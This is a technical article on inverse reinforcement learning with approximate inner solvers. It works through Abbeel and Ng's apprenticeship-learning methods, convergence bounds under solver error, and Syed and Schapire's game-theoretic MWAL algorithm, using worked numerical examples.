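# Inverse reinforcement learning with an approximate inner solver: when learned reward weights fail to reproduce the expert's feature counts

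## What inverse reinforcement learning computes, and where the solver comes in

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much of it as possible. IRL instead starts from an expert's demonstrations, such as recorded driving, and looks for a reward that the expert's behaviour would maximise. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. In his formulation, reproduced in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018), the task is to determine the reward an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its physical environment. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes later applications, including teaching a model helicopter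 a pilot's manoeuvres and predicting taxi routes.

Most IRL algorithms guess a reward, compute the best policy for it, compare that policy with the expert, and adjust the guess. The classical proofs assume that the solver finds a best policy, but on problems of realistic size it usually finds a worse one. How much that matters depends on whether the goal is a policy that behaves like the expert or a reward that yields expert behaviour when optimised from scratch.

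### Rewards, policies and feature counts

Inverse reinforcement learning is usually set in a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state, and its value is the expected discounted sum of rewards an agent collects by following it.

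IRL algorithms seldom search over all reward functions. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that a designer can list k features of a state, φ(s) = (φ₁(s), …, φₖ(s)), each between 0 and 1. In their driving simulator some features recorded which lane the car was in and others how far away the closest car in that lane was. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, R(s) = w·φ(s), and the unknown shrinks to the k reward weights in w. The value of a policy then factors:

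E[Σ γ^t R(s_t)] = E[Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t)] = w·E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)] = w·μ(π)

The weights can be moved outside the expectation because they are the same on every trajectory. This leaves μ(π), a list of k numbers called the policy's feature counts (many papers write "feature expectations"). Each entry is the expected discounted total of one feature under the policy; for a driver, one entry is roughly the discounted time in the right-hand lane. Under rewards of this form, nothing else about a policy affects its value. The expert's counts, μ_E, are easy to estimate without knowing the expert's reward, by summing the discounted features along each recorded trajectory until the remaining terms are negligible, then averaging over trajectories.

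Feature counts are therefore a natural target. If a learner's counts are within distance ε of the expert's, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its value is within ε of the expert's for every weight vector of length at most 1. The expert's true weights are among these, so a learner that matches the counts does as well as the expert, even if the true weights remain unknown.

### Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

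Finding the true weights is in fact hopeless without further assumptions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked for which rewards a given policy is optimal. Write P_a for the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and relabel the actions so that the expert always takes a₁. The condition they proved, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out for a general reader, is that for every other action a

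(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every entry, where R lists the reward of each state. The factor (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the list of state values under the expert's policy. So the condition requires that the expert's action lead, on average, to next states at least as good as those that any other action leads to.

An all-zero reward passes this test because it makes every policy optimal. Excluding it helps little, since many other rewards also pass. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2023) gives a recipe for constructing them. It assigns any number V(s) to each state s. The expert's action in s gets the reward V(s) minus γ times the expected V of the next state. Every other action gets the same quantity, computed for its own next states, minus any penalty of zero or more. The expert's policy is optimal under every reward built this way, and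 every reward that makes it optimal has this form. Requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of a short list of features excludes most of these rewards, but rarely leaves only one.

Ng and Russell called this ambiguity degeneracy and addressed it by adding preferences among the rewards that fit. Their linear program picks one with a large gap between the expert's action and the next best, and with small rewards overall. Later methods use other criteria. More data of the same kind does not remove the need for a criterion, because the ambiguity remains even with perfect knowledge of the optimal policy. Varied data can remove it in some cases. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, for experts who maximise reward plus entropy, demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determine the reward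 up to a constant.

### The two nested loops

IRL needs no inner solver when the decision process is small and known and the expert's policy is fully specified. The optimality conditions are linear in the reward, and a single optimisation can handle them all. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) formulates one version as a convex quadratic program, with slack for an expert who is only nearly optimal. An inner solver is needed when only the expert's trajectories are available. Ng and Russell's third algorithm handles that case by comparing the expert with other policies, which the solver has to produce.

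1. Estimate the expert's feature counts μ_E from the demonstrations and choose some starting weights w.
2. Run the inner solver, a planning or reinforcement-learning routine that looks for the policy π with the highest w·μ(π).
3. Compute that policy's feature counts, either from the transition probabilities or by running the policy and averaging.
4. Compare μ(π) with μ_E and change w, typically raising the weight of features that the expert accumulates more of than the learner.
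5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the gap is small.

Steps 3 to 5 make up the outer loop, and step 2 contains its own loop. Value iteration, the textbook solver for small problems, keeps an estimate of every state's value and repeatedly replaces it with the state's reward plus the discounted value of the best available next step. Arora and Doshi note that this solving step takes up most of each round's running time, and that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables needed to describe one. Value iteration is exact on the 128 by 128 grid where Abbeel and Ng used it, but it is infeasible for a robot arm.

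The nested structure is still standard. *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues, 2026) treats IRL as a bilevel problem, where the inner problem is policy optimisation and the outer problem is the mismatch with the expert data. Its formula for updating the reward relies on an identity that holds at the inner optimum, so it also assumes exact solving. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) describes alternating between the two problems as the traditional form of IRL and proposes to drop the alternation.

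### How a solver falls short

Theorists usually describe an imperfect solver by one number, ε. A policy is ε-optimal for weights w if its value is within ε of the best achievable value under w. Some recent analyses require only an expert-competitive policy, which does at least as well as the expert under the current reward. In practice, solvers fall short for several reasons, and some fit these definitions better than others.

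Stopping value iteration early is the most benign approximation. Each sweep multiplies the worst-case error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99 about 69 sweeps are enough to halve it. Someone who stops after a fixed number of sweeps therefore knows roughly what ε is and can reduce it by running more.

A solver can deliberately shorten its horizon by planning with a discount factor γ̂ below the true γ₀, so that distant rewards count for almost nothing. Xu and colleagues bound the resulting loss at (γ₀ − γ̂)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)) times the largest reward. For γ₀ = 0.99 and γ̂ = 0.9, the bound is 90 times the largest reward, and no policy can be worth more than 100 times that reward, so the bound guarantees very little. Yet they argue that a shorter horizon can help when there are few demonstrations, because it leaves fewer distinct policies to choose from and so reduces overfitting. Their bound on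 the total error reflects this in a second term that grows with γ̂, and their experiments on four tasks supported the argument. However, their result applies to a policy optimised for the learned reward with the learned horizon, and doesn't cover planning with the learned reward and the true horizon.

Other shortcuts change the problem the solver works on. Abbeel and Ng solved a discretised version of their driving task, and larger problems call for function approximation, which replaces a table of values or actions with a neural network or some other compact formula. If no setting of the network's parameters represents the best policy, extra computing time will not find it. Solvers that improve a policy by following a gradient can also settle in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a quite different one is better. Osa and colleagues list guided policy search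 and trust region policy optimization, two methods that improve a policy step by step, among the solvers in use. Many implementations stop even these before convergence, taking a few gradient steps after each change of w and carrying the half-trained policy into the next round. An ε exists in all of these cases, but usually nobody knows its value, so a theorem that assumes an ε-optimal solver is hard to apply.

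Sampling causes two separate errors. A solver that learns from simulated trajectories may return a worse policy, and the feature counts estimated for that policy in step 3 may be inaccurate. The second error would remain even if the policy were perfect.

### Nearly the same value, very different counts

A nearly optimal policy can have feature counts far from those of the optimal policy. For example, suppose a process has one state, two actions and γ = 0.9, and its features depend on the action, which doesn't affect the derivation above. Action A yields features (1, 0) and action B yields (0, 0.99). Always choosing A gives feature counts (10, 0), and always choosing B gives (0, 9.9). With weights w = (1, 1), the policies have values 10 and 9.9, a difference of one per cent. Their feature counts are about 14 apart, which is very close to the largest distance possible with two features and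 this discount factor.

The reason is that near-optimality constrains only one number, w·μ(π), while matching the expert requires all k entries of μ(π) to be right. The counts can change a lot in any direction nearly perpendicular to w with almost no loss of value, provided that some policy has those counts. A more accurate solver helps when the best policy is unique, but a large gain in accuracy can bring only a small improvement in the counts. In the example, a policy's value must be within about 0.007 of optimal to guarantee that its counts are within 1 of (10, 0).

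A small solver error can carry over into the weights. Suppose that the expert always chooses A and the current guess is w = (1, 1). An exact solver returns A, so the gap in the counts is zero and the weights don't change. A solver with a tolerance of 0.1 may return B, in which case the outer loop computes a gap of (10, −9.9) and changes weights that already explained the expert's choices. The gradient bias is this error in the update, caused by using the approximate policy's counts in place of the exact ones.

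Such policies are easy to find outside toy problems. In *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022) trained sets of policies to make their feature counts as different as possible while keeping at least a fraction α of the best achievable reward. This objective is Abbeel and Ng's matching objective with the sign reversed. A simulated walker rewarded for standing learned to stand on both legs, on either leg with the other lifted forward or backward, with its legs spread, and while stamping, all with high reward. Lowering α admits more policies and so more variety, as *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (2021) notes for the same constraint. The walker shows that near-optimal policies can behave very differently, but these policies were trained to differ, and an ordinary solver may well stray less.

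### Three policies that are easy to confuse

When an IRL run ends, "the learned policy" can mean three things.

A mixed policy picks one of the policies found during the loop at random at the start of each trajectory and follows it to the end. Its feature counts are the weighted average of its components' counts, so it can match target counts that no single component matches. The last policy found inside the loop is still affected by all the earlier weights in methods that take a few gradient steps per round. A retrained policy is optimised from scratch for the final weights.

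In the example above, mixing and retraining give different results even when every solve is exact. Suppose the expert chooses A and B equally often, so its feature counts are (5, 4.95). A mixed policy that follows "always A" or "always B" with probability one half each matches these counts. Retraining doesn't. With w = (1, 1), an exact solver returns a policy with counts (10, 0), about 7 away from the expert's. If the weights favour the second feature enough, it returns one with counts (0, 9.9), also about 7 away. The expert is optimal only when the weights are proportional to (0.99, 1), but then every policy is equally good and the solver may return any of them. So no weights make ordinary retraining reliably reproduce the expert's counts. Soft-optimal policies, which maximise reward plus entropy and so make better actions more likely but not certain, avoid this particular problem.

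Published algorithms do not always return weights with a policy computed for them. Abbeel and Ng's loop checks whether to stop just before solving for the newest weights, so when it stops, it has not computed a policy for them. It returns the earlier policies for a designer to choose from or mix, and Abbeel and Ng say that their theory gives no guarantee about the weights. The version in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) returns the newest weights with the earlier policy that best matches the expert, and a reader could easily assume that the policy is optimal for those weights.

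Someone who only wants to imitate the expert in the same environment can use the mixed policy and ignore the weights. The usual argument for learning a reward is that it carries over to other environments. Arora and Doshi observe that a slight change, such as noisier transitions, can make a learned policy useless while the reward still applies. Using the reward in the changed environment requires training a new policy. Their preferred measure of accuracy, the inverse learning error, therefore compares the value of the expert's policy with that of the optimal policy for the learned reward, both evaluated under the true reward. In their gridworld experiments, Abbeel and Ng scored the best policy in the set that the loop returned, which can score well even when the inverse learning error is large.

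## 2004: matching feature counts with an exact solver, and what an error does to the proof

Abbeel and Ng gave two versions of the nested loop, which differ in how they choose the next weights. They proved that with an exact solver, both produce a mixed policy whose feature counts match the expert's as closely as desired. They assumed exactness "for simplicity of exposition" and wrote that the extension to approximate solvers "offers no special difficulties", referring readers to a longer version of the paper. In 2016, *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* warned that imitation methods which solve a series of planning problems can degrade significantly when the solutions are not optimal. Both statements can be true, because a solver error increases the mixed policy's final mismatch by at most the size of the error, provided one formula gets a small correction, but nothing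 in the method keeps the error small. The proof also doesn't cover the learned weights.

### The max-margin and projection methods

The max-margin method starts from an arbitrary policy and keeps every policy it finds. Each round begins with a search for weights of length at most 1 under which the expert beats all of those policies by the widest possible margin:

t = max over ‖w‖ ≤ 1 of [ min over j of w·(μ_E − μ(π_j)) ]

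If t is at most ε, the loop stops. Otherwise the solver computes an optimal policy for the new weights, the algorithm adds that policy to the collection, and the next round begins. Choosing the weights is the same problem a support vector machine solves when it separates two groups of points with the widest gap. Here one group contains only μ_E and the other contains the learner's counts.

Mixing policies from the collection can produce any weighted average of the points μ(π_j), and the set of these averages is their convex hull. When μ_E lies outside the hull, the margin t is also the distance from μ_E to the nearest point of the hull, and w points from there towards μ_E. So when the loop stops, some mixture of the policies already found has feature counts within ε of the expert's, and a second small optimisation finds the mixing probabilities. In k dimensions, any weighted average of the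 points is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of them, so a designer who would rather choose a single policy by inspection needs to look at no more than k + 1 policies.

The projection method avoids the search for a widest margin by keeping track of a single point μ̄, the counts of the current mixture. Its weights are w = μ_E − μ̄. When the solver returns a policy with counts μ′, the method moves μ̄ to the point closest to μ_E on the line through μ̄ and μ′:

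μ̄ ← μ̄ + λ(μ′ − μ̄), with λ = (μ′ − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ′ − μ̄‖²

The number λ is the probability that the new mixture gives to the new policy, so it has to lie between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose that a process has three deterministic policies, with counts (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that the expert follows the second or the third with equal probability, so that μ_E = (0.5, 0.5). The projection method starts at (0, 0), a distance of 0.71 from the expert. The first weights, (0.5, 0.5), make the other two policies equally good. If the solver returns (1, 0), the mixture moves to (0.5, 0), which is 0.5 from the expert. The weights are now (0, 0.5), the solver returns (0, 1), and the mixture moves to (0.3, 0.4), at a distance of 0.22. The next two rounds only reduce the distance to 0.19 and 0.16, because each round only slightly shrinks the useless starting policy's share of the mixture.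 The max-margin method finishes after the second solve, because its hull then contains an equal mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) that the projection method is a case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a general method from 1956 for minimising a convex function over a convex set. The algorithm repeatedly finds the point in the set that minimises a linear approximation of the function, then moves part of the way towards it. Here the function is half the squared distance to μ_E, the weights w are its negative gradient, and finding the minimising point means solving the decision process. The connection also suggests a way to speed up the slow progress in the example by adding "away steps", which take probability from a policy that no longer helps. With these steps, the distance shrinks geometrically, at a rate that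 depends on the shape of the set of achievable counts.

Abbeel and Ng proved that both of their methods stop after at most

O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

rounds, where k is the number of features. Zahavy and colleagues removed the logarithm by applying the standard analysis of Frank–Wolfe.

### Where the proof uses optimality

Abbeel and Ng's Lemma 3 measures the progress made in one round. Let D be the distance from μ̄ to μ_E, and rescale w to length 1, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Let B be the largest distance between the counts of any two policies, which is at most √k/(1 − γ). Assume for now that some policy achieves μ_E exactly.

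Draw one line from μ̄ to the expert's counts and another from μ̄ to the new policy's counts, and call the angle between them θ. Projecting μ_E onto the second line leaves a distance of D·sin θ. So the new policy helps if it lies in roughly the same direction as the expert. An optimal policy satisfies w·μ′ ≥ w·μ_E, since it does at least as well as every policy, including the expert's. Its counts therefore lie at least D away from μ̄ in the direction of w, and they lie at most B away in total. This gives cos θ ≥ D/B, and so

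(new distance)² ≤ D²(1 − D²/B²)

In the same notation, Abbeel and Ng's factor is B²/(B² + D²), which is slightly weaker but nearly the same for small D. The inequality implies that 1/D² grows by at least 1/B² in each round, so the distance falls to ε within B²/ε² rounds, which is the bound without the logarithm.

The proof uses optimality in one other place, to show that λ is at most 1. If λ were greater than 1, the projected point would lie beyond μ′, and no mixture of the policies found so far would have those feature counts. The inequality w·μ′ ≥ w·μ_E rules this out as well.

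Both steps hold for any expert-competitive policy, because neither compares the new policy with the best one. The bound on the number of rounds also stays the same. This requirement can be much weaker than optimality. In the second round of the example, the weights (0, 0.5) give the expert a value of 0.25 and the best policy a value of 0.5, so a policy worth half as much as the best would have been enough. Work from 2022 onwards builds algorithms on this weaker requirement.

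### When the new policy falls short of the expert

Now suppose that the solver returns a policy that does worse than the expert under the current weights. Call the difference the shortfall, e = w·μ_E − w·μ′, measured with w at length 1. The new policy's counts now lie at least D − e away from μ̄ in the direction of w, instead of D. As long as D is larger than e, the same argument gives

(new distance)² ≤ D²(1 − (D − e)²/B²)

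The second use of optimality needs more care, because λ can now exceed 1. The remedy is to cap it at 1, which means dropping the old mixture and adopting the new policy outright. The squared distance to the expert is then

‖μ_E − μ′‖² = D² − 2(μ′ − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) + ‖μ′ − μ̄‖²

When λ exceeds 1, the last term is smaller than (μ′ − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄), and that product is at least D(D − e). The squared distance is therefore below D² − D(D − e) = D·e, so this case also makes progress if D is larger than e.

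So both cases guarantee progress only until the distance D reaches the shortfall e. The error barely slows that progress. While D is at least e + ε, the difference D − e is at least the fraction ε/(e + ε) of D, so 1/D² grows by at least (ε/(e + ε))²/B² per round. After B²/ε² rounds, the distance is at most e + ε. With an exact solver, the same number of rounds guarantees a distance of at most ε.

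This supports Abbeel and Ng's remark. Ambainis and Lim obtained the supplement to the 2004 paper from Abbeel and Ng, and describe its argument in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025). The full proof allows for an estimate of μ_E that no policy achieves, and shows convergence to a small ball around the estimate. Errors from the subroutines increase the radius of that ball but not the number of rounds. The shortfall gives the same result, because if the estimate is a distance ρ from the nearest achievable counts, even an optimal policy can fall short of it by up to ρ, and an ε-optimal policy by up to ρ + ε.

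Unlike ε, the shortfall is easy to measure. The loop already has estimates of μ_E and μ′, so computing it takes one inner product per round. If the shortfall stays above zero by more than sampling noise can explain, either the solver is failing or no available policy can match the expert's feature counts.

Suppose that μ_E lies inside the set of achievable counts, at least a distance r from its boundary. Then for any weights of length 1, some policy beats the expert by at least r. A solver with an error below r therefore always returns an expert-competitive policy, and the loop converges all the way despite the error. But an expert who is optimal for some reward lies on the boundary, as Zahavy and colleagues note in the Frank–Wolfe paper. Solver errors therefore matter most under the usual IRL assumption that the expert is optimising something.

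If more computation makes the solver more accurate, tightening its tolerance each round can remove the floor. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) studied a larger family of problems, in which the goal is any convex function of how often a policy visits each state and action. Their loop also alternates between solving for a policy and updating a reward. They showed that it reaches any desired accuracy ε if the solver's tolerance in round n is 1/n, or 1/√n with a slower rule for updating the reward. The total number of samples grows as 1/ε³ under the first schedule and 1/ε⁴ under the second. This fits the bound above, since the tolerance has to shrink along with the distance. Such a schedule doesn't help when extra computation leaves the error unchanged, as when the solver is stuck in a local optimum.

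### A loop that stalls

The floor can occur with an actual solver as well as in the proof. Suppose three policies have feature counts (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 1), and the expert chooses the first or the third with equal probability, so μ_E = (0.5, 0.5). Suppose also that the solver searches only near its starting policy, so it finds (0.9, 0.1) but never (0, 1).

The loop starts at (1, 0), a distance of 0.707 from the expert. The weights, scaled to length 1, are (−0.707, 0.707). Under them, the expert's value is 0 and the solver's policy has a value of −0.566, so the shortfall is 0.566. The best policy has a value of 0.707, so the error relative to the optimum is 1.27, more than twice the shortfall. The formula for λ gives 5, the cap reduces it to 1, and the mixture moves to (0.9, 0.1), reducing the distance to 0.566. The weights still point in the same direction, so the solver returns (0.9,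 0.1) again and the loop stalls. The remaining distance exactly equals the shortfall, so no bound based only on the shortfall can guarantee a smaller distance.

The projection formula that Abbeel and Ng printed has no cap on λ, because an exact solver doesn't need one when some policy achieves μ_E. Without a cap, λ = 5 moves μ̄ from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the method computes a distance of zero and stops. But the mixing "probabilities" are 5 and −4, and no real mixture of the two policies comes closer to μ_E than 0.566. Zahavy and colleagues recommend the cap for cases where noise in the demonstrations puts μ_E out of reach, but an approximate solver makes it necessary even with perfect data. The max-margin method avoids this error because it measures the distance to the hull of the policies it has found.

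Retraining on the stalled loop's weights with an exact solver returns (0, 1), which is 0.707 from the expert. This is a worse match than the stalled mixture and no closer than the policy the loop started from.

Even with an exact solver, the weights in both of Abbeel and Ng's methods change direction from round to round, because they point along the remaining mismatch in feature counts. In the first example, the projection method's weights are (0.2, 0.1) after two rounds, which favour (1, 0), and about (0.09, 0.16) after three, which favour (0, 1). The mixture's feature counts keep approaching the expert's, but those of a policy retrained on either set of weights are 0.71 away. If the projection method matches the expert's counts exactly, its weights all become zero and are uninformative as a reward.

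Zahavy and colleagues prove a general version of this problem in the 2021 paper. For some convex goals, no fixed reward has exactly the right policies as its optimal ones, because every reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy and some goals can only be met by a policy that randomises. Their algorithm therefore returns an average of the policies it finds, as Abbeel and Ng's mixture does.

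### A bound with a square root

Ambainis and Lim wrote out a version of the 2004 algorithm with an approximate solver, as a step towards a quantum algorithm. The quantum version is quadratically faster per round in the number of features and in the number of actions, but depends worse on ε. Their convergence theorem covers a solver that returns ε_RL-optimal policies and gives a bound of

O( k / ((1 − γ)²(ε² − ε_RL)) · log( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) ) )

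rounds, on the condition that ε ≥ √ε_RL. By this condition, a final distance of 0.1 requires a solver error of at most 0.01. The stall bound only requires the error to be below 0.1.

The two conditions agree once the rewards are on the same scale. Ambainis and Lim's lemma uses the weights w = μ_E − μ̄ without rescaling them to length 1. These weights have length D, so every reward is D times as large as it would be with weights of length 1. A solver error of ε_RL on the lemma's scale is therefore a shortfall of at most ε_RL/D with weights of length 1. Progress requires ε_RL/D < D, which is the same as D > √ε_RL.

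But the algorithm they list sends weights of length 1 to the solver, so the square root is stricter than necessary whenever the target is below 1. The solver they use needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε_RL². Someone who follows the listed algorithm and the stated condition at ε = 0.1 would ask for roughly ten times the accuracy needed and use about a hundred times as many samples.

The proof also has errors in its constants. With the origin at μ̄, the solver's guarantee gives (μ′ − μ_E)·μ_E ≥ −ε_RL. The next line doubles the left side but not the right. With the correct term, −2ε_RL, the argument shows progress only while D² is greater than 2.5·ε_RL; with the printed −ε_RL, the threshold would be 1.5·ε_RL. Either way, the lemma does not cover distances just above √ε_RL, although the theorem claims to. In the theorem's proof, Ambainis and Lim replace a logarithm in a denominator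 with something larger, which understates the number of rounds the argument requires.

The theorem survives these errors, at least when some policy achieves μ_E and the solver receives weights of length D. Putting e = ε_RL/D into the stall bound gives

(new distance)² ≤ D² − (D² − ε_RL)²/B²

After n rounds, D² is therefore at most ε_RL + B²/n. When λ reaches the cap, the squared distance immediately falls below D·e = ε_RL. So k/((1 − γ)²(ε² − ε_RL)) rounds are enough for any target ε above √ε_RL, and the bound doesn't need the logarithm.

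### What the experiments could test

Abbeel and Ng's gridworld experiment used exact value iteration, so it couldn't test their remark about approximate solvers. The agent could move in four directions, but each attempt had a 30 per cent chance of producing a random move instead. They divided the grid into 64 square blocks and gave each block its own feature. Each block had a one in ten chance of having a positive reward. Over 40 runs, the two methods approached the expert's counts at similar speeds, with the projection method slightly ahead. Inverse reinforcement learning needed only a few demonstrations to perform close to the expert, far fewer than three simpler methods that copied the expert's actions directly.

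In the Frank–Wolfe paper, Zahavy and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with a rough solver, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error. On a 5 by 5 grid with four actions, they ran it for 300 steps per round, an average of three for each combination of state and action. In a driving simulator they used 1,000 steps. They compared the projection method with the away-step version, which came closer to the expert over ten runs in each setting. Its advantage grew when they gave more computation to the solver and to the estimation of feature counts. If solver error put a floor on the distance to the expert, it would have this effect, because a faster outer loop gains little near the floor. However, they describe the effect of the two budgets together, and noisy estimates of the feature counts could also have made the difference between the methods harder to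 see.

Abbeel and Ng did use an approximate solver in their second experiment, a highway driving simulator, because they discretised the task. The car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic, and could move into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Five of the 15 features described the car's lateral position, and the other ten described the nearest other car. One author demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes. After the loop had run for 30 rounds, they chose one policy per style by inspection. They report that the learned driving resembled the demonstration in every case.

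The counts agree less well in the "nasty" style, in which the aim was to hit as many cars as possible. The lane entries add up to 1, so they can be read as shares of driving time:

| Feature | Expert | Learned policy | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.234 |
| Left lane | 0.063 | 0.105 | 0.009 |
| Middle lane | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.049 |
| Right lane | 0.470 | 0.576 | 0.058 |

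Neither driver left the road. Abbeel and Ng report six features for each style. Across those six, the learned policy's feature counts are about 0.19 from the expert's in this style, and at most about 0.05 in the other four.

The table gives some evidence that the discretised solver did not cause the mismatch in feature counts. On the printed features, the learned policy has a value of 0.081 under the weights the solver used to compute it, and the expert has 0.078. The solver's policy therefore does no worse than the expert, unless the nine features missing from the table reverse the order. The weights for the middle and right lanes are also nearly equal. Moving 15 per cent of the driving time from one lane to the other changes the value by about 0.001, so even a very accurate solver could produce lane counts quite different from the expert's.

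Other causes are at least as plausible. The table compares the expert with a single policy, while the theory guarantees a match only for a mixture. Abbeel and Ng chose that policy for how it drove, and it needn't be the one with the closest counts. The loop ended after 30 rounds whether or not it had converged. The expert's counts came from one trajectory of 1,200 time steps, in traffic that the learner would never meet again in the same form. Given about 19,000 demonstrations, Abbeel and Ng's second theorem guarantees a final distance of 0.1 on the table's scale, with 95 per cent probability. That is a worst-case figure, but *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning* (2010) also found, in gridworlds and car races, that the quality of learned policies is highly sensitive to errors in the expert's estimated counts. Isolating the solver's error would require solving again with the same weights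 and a finer discretisation, then checking whether the counts change. Abbeel and Ng report no such comparison.

Abbeel and Ng's theory guarantees nothing about the weights, but they observed that the printed values generally make intuitive sense. Collisions have a weight of −0.077 in the "nice" style and 0.234 in the nasty one. The finer preferences are less clear. The nice driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left lane, but the learned weights are 0.0078 for the middle lane and 0.0077 for the left. Each printed set of weights corresponds to the policy printed with it, which isn't true of the weights left over when the loop stops. Running the solver again with the printed weights and the same discretisation should produce much the same driving. The experiment doesn't show what driving those weights would produce with a different solver, or with the same solver on a different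 road.

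## 2007–2008: apprenticeship learning as a game, with solver error in the bound

Abbeel and Ng discussed the effect of an approximate solver only in a remark and a supplement. Syed and Schapire included it in the main theorem of their 2007 paper, *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, where solver error is one of four errors that add up. They also changed the goal so that the learner must do about as well as the expert under the true reward but need not match the expert's feature counts. Their learner sometimes does better than the expert.

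### A game over policies and rewards

The game has two players. One chooses a policy, possibly mixed, and the other chooses reward weights. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, and each feature lies between −1 and 1. The policy player receives the learner's value minus the expert's, and the reward player tries to make this difference as small as possible. If both play well, the result is

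v* = max over ψ of [ min over w of w·(μ(ψ) − μ_E) ]

where ψ is a mixed policy. The worst weights for ψ put everything on the feature where it trails the expert most, or leads by least. So v* is the largest lead that a policy can have over the expert on every feature at once. It is never negative, because copying the expert gives a lead of zero. The reward player could choose the true weights, so a policy that achieves v* does at least as well as the expert whatever those weights are.

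By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v* stays the same if the reward player commits first. The policy player then knows the weights, so finding its best reply is an ordinary planning problem. This helps because the game is far too large to write down. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |A|^|S| deterministic policies.

### The algorithm line by line

Syed and Schapire adapted a method for playing very large games and called the result Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning (MWAL).

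1. Estimate μ_E from the demonstrations, fix the number of rounds T, and set β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)).
2. Give each feature i a score W(i) = 1.
3. Divide the scores by their sum to get the weights w.
4. Run the solver to find an ε_P-optimal policy for the reward w·φ(s).
5. Estimate that policy's feature counts μ to within ε_F in every entry.
6. For each feature, compute g(i) = ((1 − γ)(μ(i) − μ_E(i)) + 2)/4 and multiply W(i) by β^g(i).
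7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until T rounds are complete. Return the mixed policy that picks each of the T policies with probability 1/T.

The number g(i) lies between 0 and 1, and equals ½ when the learner's count matches the expert's. Because β is below 1, features where the learner's count is above the expert's lose weight relative to features where it is below. With k = 10 and T = 37,300, β is about 0.989, so one round changes the ratio of two weights by at most about 1.1 per cent.

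MWAL can recover from an update based on the wrong policy. In the earlier example, the expert always chooses action A, with feature counts (10, 0), and action B gives (0, 9.9). Under weights (½, ½), a solver with a tolerance of 0.05 may return B, and the update then raises the weight of the first feature. B is then more than 0.05 worse than A, so the solver has to return A, and the weights stop changing. Only one of the T policies in the final mixture is B.

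### The error budget

Syed and Schapire's Theorem 2 guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the mixed policy's value is at least V(π_E) + v* − ε, where V(π_E) is the expert's value. It requires

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²) rounds and m ≥ 2 ln(2k/δ) / (ε′(1 − γ))² demonstrations,

where ε′ is one third of what remains of ε after subtracting these amounts:

| Source of error | Amount subtracted from ε |
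| --- | --- |
| The solver's policy is only ε_P-optimal | ε_P |
| Estimates of the learner's feature counts are off by up to ε_F | 2ε_F |
| Demonstrations stop after finitely many steps | 2ε_H |
| No weighted sum of the features gives the true reward exactly | 2ε_R/(1 − γ) |

For γ = 0.9, demonstrations of 53 steps keep ε_H at 0.05. The last row can add the most to the bound, because an error of ε_R in each state's reward builds up along the trajectory. At the same γ, a representation error of 0.01 adds as much as a solver error of 0.2.

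Suppose k = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, on a scale where values run from −10 to 10, and the other three errors are zero. An exact solver needs about 37,300 rounds, and a solver with an error of 0.2 needs about 103,600. A solver error of 0.5 equals ε, so the theorem gives no guarantee at this ε for any number of rounds. If the number of rounds stays at 37,300, a solver error of 0.2 raises the guaranteed ε from 0.5 to 0.7. As in the stall bound for the projection method, the solver error adds to the final result once and doesn't compound over the rounds.

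Syed (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, gives the full proof. Solver error enters the proof in a single line, which compares the values of the policies found with the best achievable values, averaged over all rounds, so the bound depends on the average error rather than the worst. A solver that is exact in nine rounds out of ten and off by 2 in the tenth gets the same bound as one that is always off by 0.2. To do as well as the expert, without the extra v*, the solver's policies only need to be expert-competitive on average.

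Even a better analysis could not remove the solver's error term from the bound entirely. With a single feature, that feature's weight is always 1, so MWAL solves the same planning problem in every round. If the expert is optimal and the solver's policy is always worse by ε_P, then MWAL's mixed policy is also worse than the expert by ε_P.

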